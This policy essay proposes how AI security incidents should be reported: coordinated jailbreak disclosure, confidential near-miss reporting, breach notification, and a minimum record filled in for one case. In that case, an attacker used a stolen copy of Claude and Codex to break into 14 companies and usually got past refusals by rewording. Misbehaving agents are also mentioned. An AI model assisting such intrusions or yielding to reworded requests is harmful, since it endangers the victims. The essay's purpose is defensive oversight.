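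Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to send one report to every company it concerns. The person filing it answers as few as six required questions, and the software suggests which developers, coordinators and databases should receive the report. Carnegie Mellon University says CERT/CC will review reports sent through FLARE-AI and can give a flaw a CVE number, the standard public label for a software vulnerability. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) says only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports at the launch in July 2026. FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports, which protects the people who file them but leaves someone else to count the reports.

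Jailbreak reports should go through a coordinator that notifies all affected providers at the same time. The period of secrecy should end on a set date, because a complete fix may never arrive. The coordinator could then publish the jailbreak's severity and the affected models, but keep the method private if it still works.

### Near misses and completed break-ins

Aviation has a good system for learning from near misses. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that the reports are confidential and that NASA collects them for the aviation regulator. Pilots and controllers who report needn't fear discipline unless they were grossly negligent, according to *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025). A pilot who nearly landed on the wrong runway can therefore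 help others avoid the same mistake without risking her licence.

AI has no widely used equivalent. Anthropic searched its own tests for break-ins only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. A confidential report about the misbehaving agents that OpenAI's staff discovered on 27 June might have prompted Anthropic to search a few weeks earlier.

Confidentiality would be harder in AI than in aviation, because there are many thousands of pilots but only a handful of companies that train the most capable models. If a report mentioned 1,200 agents in a hacking test, anyone in the industry might guess which company was involved. The body receiving the reports would have to remove such details and perhaps publish several cases together.

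The Frontier Model Forum also wants companies to share near misses voluntarily, and warns that broad reporting duties could discourage them from doing so. Its members have an interest in avoiding such duties, but the argument is sound for events that hurt nobody. It is weaker as a reason to share the information only among competitors. A neutral recipient, like NASA in aviation, could warn developers outside the forum and publish the number of reports it received.

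Mandatory breach notification is the best model for reporting completed break-ins. Confidential reporting doesn't suit them because the victim needs to know. Notification rules already cover many victims and a few AI developers. The developer or provider should have to tell the victim directly, as well as the regulator, to avoid delays like the one in the Medicare case.

The Frontier Model Forum objects that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies have to explain causes before they have investigated. Reporting in two stages, as the European rules for victims require, solves most of this problem. The company would first report only what it knows so far, then give a full account later. The forum is right that a duty to report doesn't give anyone the staff to respond.

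An event may need more than one of these procedures. If a criminal uses a new jailbreak to rob a company, the coordinator should handle the jailbreak and the authorities should handle the break-in. The two reports need a shared case number, or they will look like separate events.

### A minimum record, filled in for one case

Several organisations would have to contribute to the same record, so it should be short. Longpre and colleagues found that people filing reports wanted few questions, while those receiving them wanted a lot of detail. Developers told the researchers that they needed to know the model's version and how the user had accessed it, but most existing forms specifically request only the model's name.

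The record below covers one operation, however many victims it has. Sidhu and colleagues consider it an open problem whether repeated failures should count as one incident or many. Either rule could work if everyone used it, but counting each operation once and recording its number of victims keeps both figures. The example is the operation run by the amateur whose logs OALABS recovered.

| Field | What the case shows | What stays unknown | Who could fill the gap |
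|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of event, detection and notice | A stolen copy of Claude was on the attacker's server by 16 February 2026, and OALABS received his files that June | When he entered each company, and when each found out | The 14 companies |
| Model and access route | Claude Opus 4.5, through the stolen copy, and GPT-5.2-Codex | Whose account he used for Codex | OpenAI |
| Safeguards' response | Ten blocks in more than 1,000 sessions, which he usually got round by rewording | Whether account monitoring noticed him, and when | Anthropic and OpenAI |
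| Grade of AI involvement | Semi-autonomous | Whether this holds for every break-in | OALABS |
| Human role | He directed the attacks, picked the targets and gave brief instructions | What he did without the agents | Police |
| Harm | Break-ins at at least 14 companies, with data stolen from several | How many people it affected, what it cost and whether anyone paid him | The companies and police |
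| Strength of evidence | Complete session logs, analysed by one research group | Whether the victims and providers agree | The companies, Anthropic and OpenAI |

This is one of the best-documented cases, yet every row has a gap. Anthropic could fill an important one, without revealing any prompts, by stating whether its monitoring had flagged the stolen account. If it had, the main failure was a slow response, and if it hadn't, the monitoring needs work.

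The evidence field needs to record separately how directly someone observed the AI's work and how many independent parties confirmed it. In this case, the direct evidence is strong but independent confirmation is weak, because Help Net Security's account relied on OALABS. A single grade, like the one in *AI Hacking Incidents*, doesn't show this difference.

An empty field could mean that nobody knows the answer or that nobody asked, so the form should offer "unknown" as a choice. Security researchers who tested early versions of FLARE-AI complained when this option was missing.

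Someone would also have to recognise when two reports describe the same attack. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that matches new reports to existing entries in the AI Incident Database by their meaning. That should work well for news articles about the same announcement, but probably less well for a provider's report about an account and a victim's report about a server, which may have almost no words in common. A coordinator could match those by confidentially comparing dates and the attacker's IP addresses.

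### Would reports help attackers or invite lawsuits?

A public collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers. Even a private one would be worth stealing, a risk that Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. But nobody needs the jailbreak itself to count attacks. The minimum record has no field for the prompt or the exploit, which can stay with the provider and the coordinator. The name of a vulnerable model could still guide attackers, so the coordinator might withhold it until the period of secrecy ends. The delay would do little harm, since trends can be analyzed a few months later.

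Companies may also fear that a report will be used against them in court. AI Frontiers notes that this gives developers a reason not to answer warnings, because a written record of a known risk could help someone prove negligence. Aviation addresses this fear by protecting people who report. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a proposal to do the same under the EU's AI rules, by separating reports from liability and setting up independent investigators.

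This protection should cover the report, not the conduct behind it. Suppose a company reports that its agent broke into a hospital. The hospital's lawyers might be barred from quoting the report, but they could still sue and use the hospital's own logs. The company would have less to fear from reporting promptly. A company that waits until the victim has found out should get no protection.

A coordinator that keeps a dated copy of each jailbreak report also gives providers less reason to ignore warnings, because they can't later claim they never heard about the problem. Some companies may respond by sharing less with the coordinator, so a few duties, such as telling victims, should be mandatory.

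### Private data, junk reports and self-grading

The privacy objection is strong because people tell models a great deal about their lives and work. Sidhu and colleagues note that logging users' data raises privacy concerns even when organisations replace names with codes. In the OALABS case, the attacker's copy of Claude still contained months of sessions from the web developer he had stolen it from, so anyone who shared the complete logs would have exposed the developer's projects too.

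The minimum record avoids most of this because it contains the provider's conclusions rather than users' conversations. A provider can withhold the attacker's prompts and still report that an agent ran most of the attack. But outsiders then have to trust the provider's conclusions. An independent investigator could check them by examining the logs of a few cases on the provider's premises, under a legal duty to keep other users' data private.

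The next objection is that the recipients would get more reports than they could handle. Software maintainers already have this problem, as Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) describes. Participants at a forum in July 2026 told the CVE Program (2026), which runs the catalogue of numbered software flaws, that higher volumes were adding work at every stage from checking a report to fixing the flaw. They also stressed that more vulnerabilities don't automatically mean more risk.

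A provider could file an individual record when it has evidence that someone entered a real system, and report all other cases as a total. This would considerably reduce the number of individual reports. Anthropic's study covered 832 banned accounts, or 16 a week, and 54 of them, about one a week, used Claude for lateral movement. Counting only lateral movement would miss an attacker who steals data from the first database they reach and goes no further. The number of individual records would therefore be higher than one a week, but probably still manageable for a small team.

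Jailbreak reports need a different filter because anyone can submit them. A coordinator could first check that the jailbreak works and gives an attacker something that ordinary tools don't.

That second check leads to the hardest objection, which is that providers score jailbreaks of their own models. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores zero, and the assessment stops there. The company may raise a score above the calculated level but not lower it. This rule is useful, but it doesn't help if the company misjudges whether a jailbreak gives attackers anything new. The dispute over Fable 5 was about this judgment, which Anthropic had made about its own model.

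The AI Frontiers article proposes that companies publish their grading rules and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. If a company overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision, which would be counted in published totals. Adam Gleave, the article's other author, runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and might gain work from such a system. The proposal is still the best available response to undergrading because it would make repeated cases visible. Outside tests, such as those in FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, provide another check.

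Each attack record should name who graded the AI's involvement. An independent team could then regrade a random sample every year. If the team often changed a provider's "assisted" to "semi-autonomous", readers would know to distrust that provider's figures.

### Which statistics would show a trend?

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) judges countries partly on whether they have published official records of how they handled particular AI incidents. This is a good minimum, because an authority can have a reporting channel for years without anyone knowing whether it works. To show trends, though, the body that collects the records would have to publish figures in a consistent form every quarter:

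- the number of jailbreaks, near misses and completed break-ins, each counted separately
- the number of attempted and successful break-ins within the operations it counts
- the share of break-ins at each grade of AI involvement, including "unknown"
- the share in which at least two independent parties confirmed the AI's role
- the median time from the event to its detection, and from detection to telling the victim
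- for each provider's models, the number and severity of reported jailbreaks and the time taken to fix them

A reporting system should date each attack by when it happened and keep earlier versions of its figures, so that readers can see how much late reports usually add. Suppose the first count for a typical quarter is 40 attacks and late reports raise it to 60 within a year. If the first count for a new quarter is 50, the best estimate of its final total is 75. Without the earlier versions, a reader might compare 50 with 60 and conclude that attacks had fallen.

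The figures also need a denominator. Firms that investigate break-ins could report how many they examined and how many showed signs that the attacker used AI. If the share with such signs rose from 10% to 30% while the firms searched equally carefully, that would be much better evidence of a real change than a longer list of AI attacks. The firms would also have to publish the share they couldn't classify, because an attacker may have used AI without leaving a trace of it.

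When providers change their detection methods, misuse can seem to rise suddenly. Providers could keep the old detection rules running for a year alongside the new ones and publish both counts. If the old rules find 100 harmful accounts in one half-year and 110 in the next, while the new rules find 200 in that second half-year, most of the apparent rise comes from better detection. Attackers may learn to avoid the old rules, so the lower count could understate the real increase. That increase would probably be between 10% and 100%, a wide range but narrower than anything the public can work out from today's reports.
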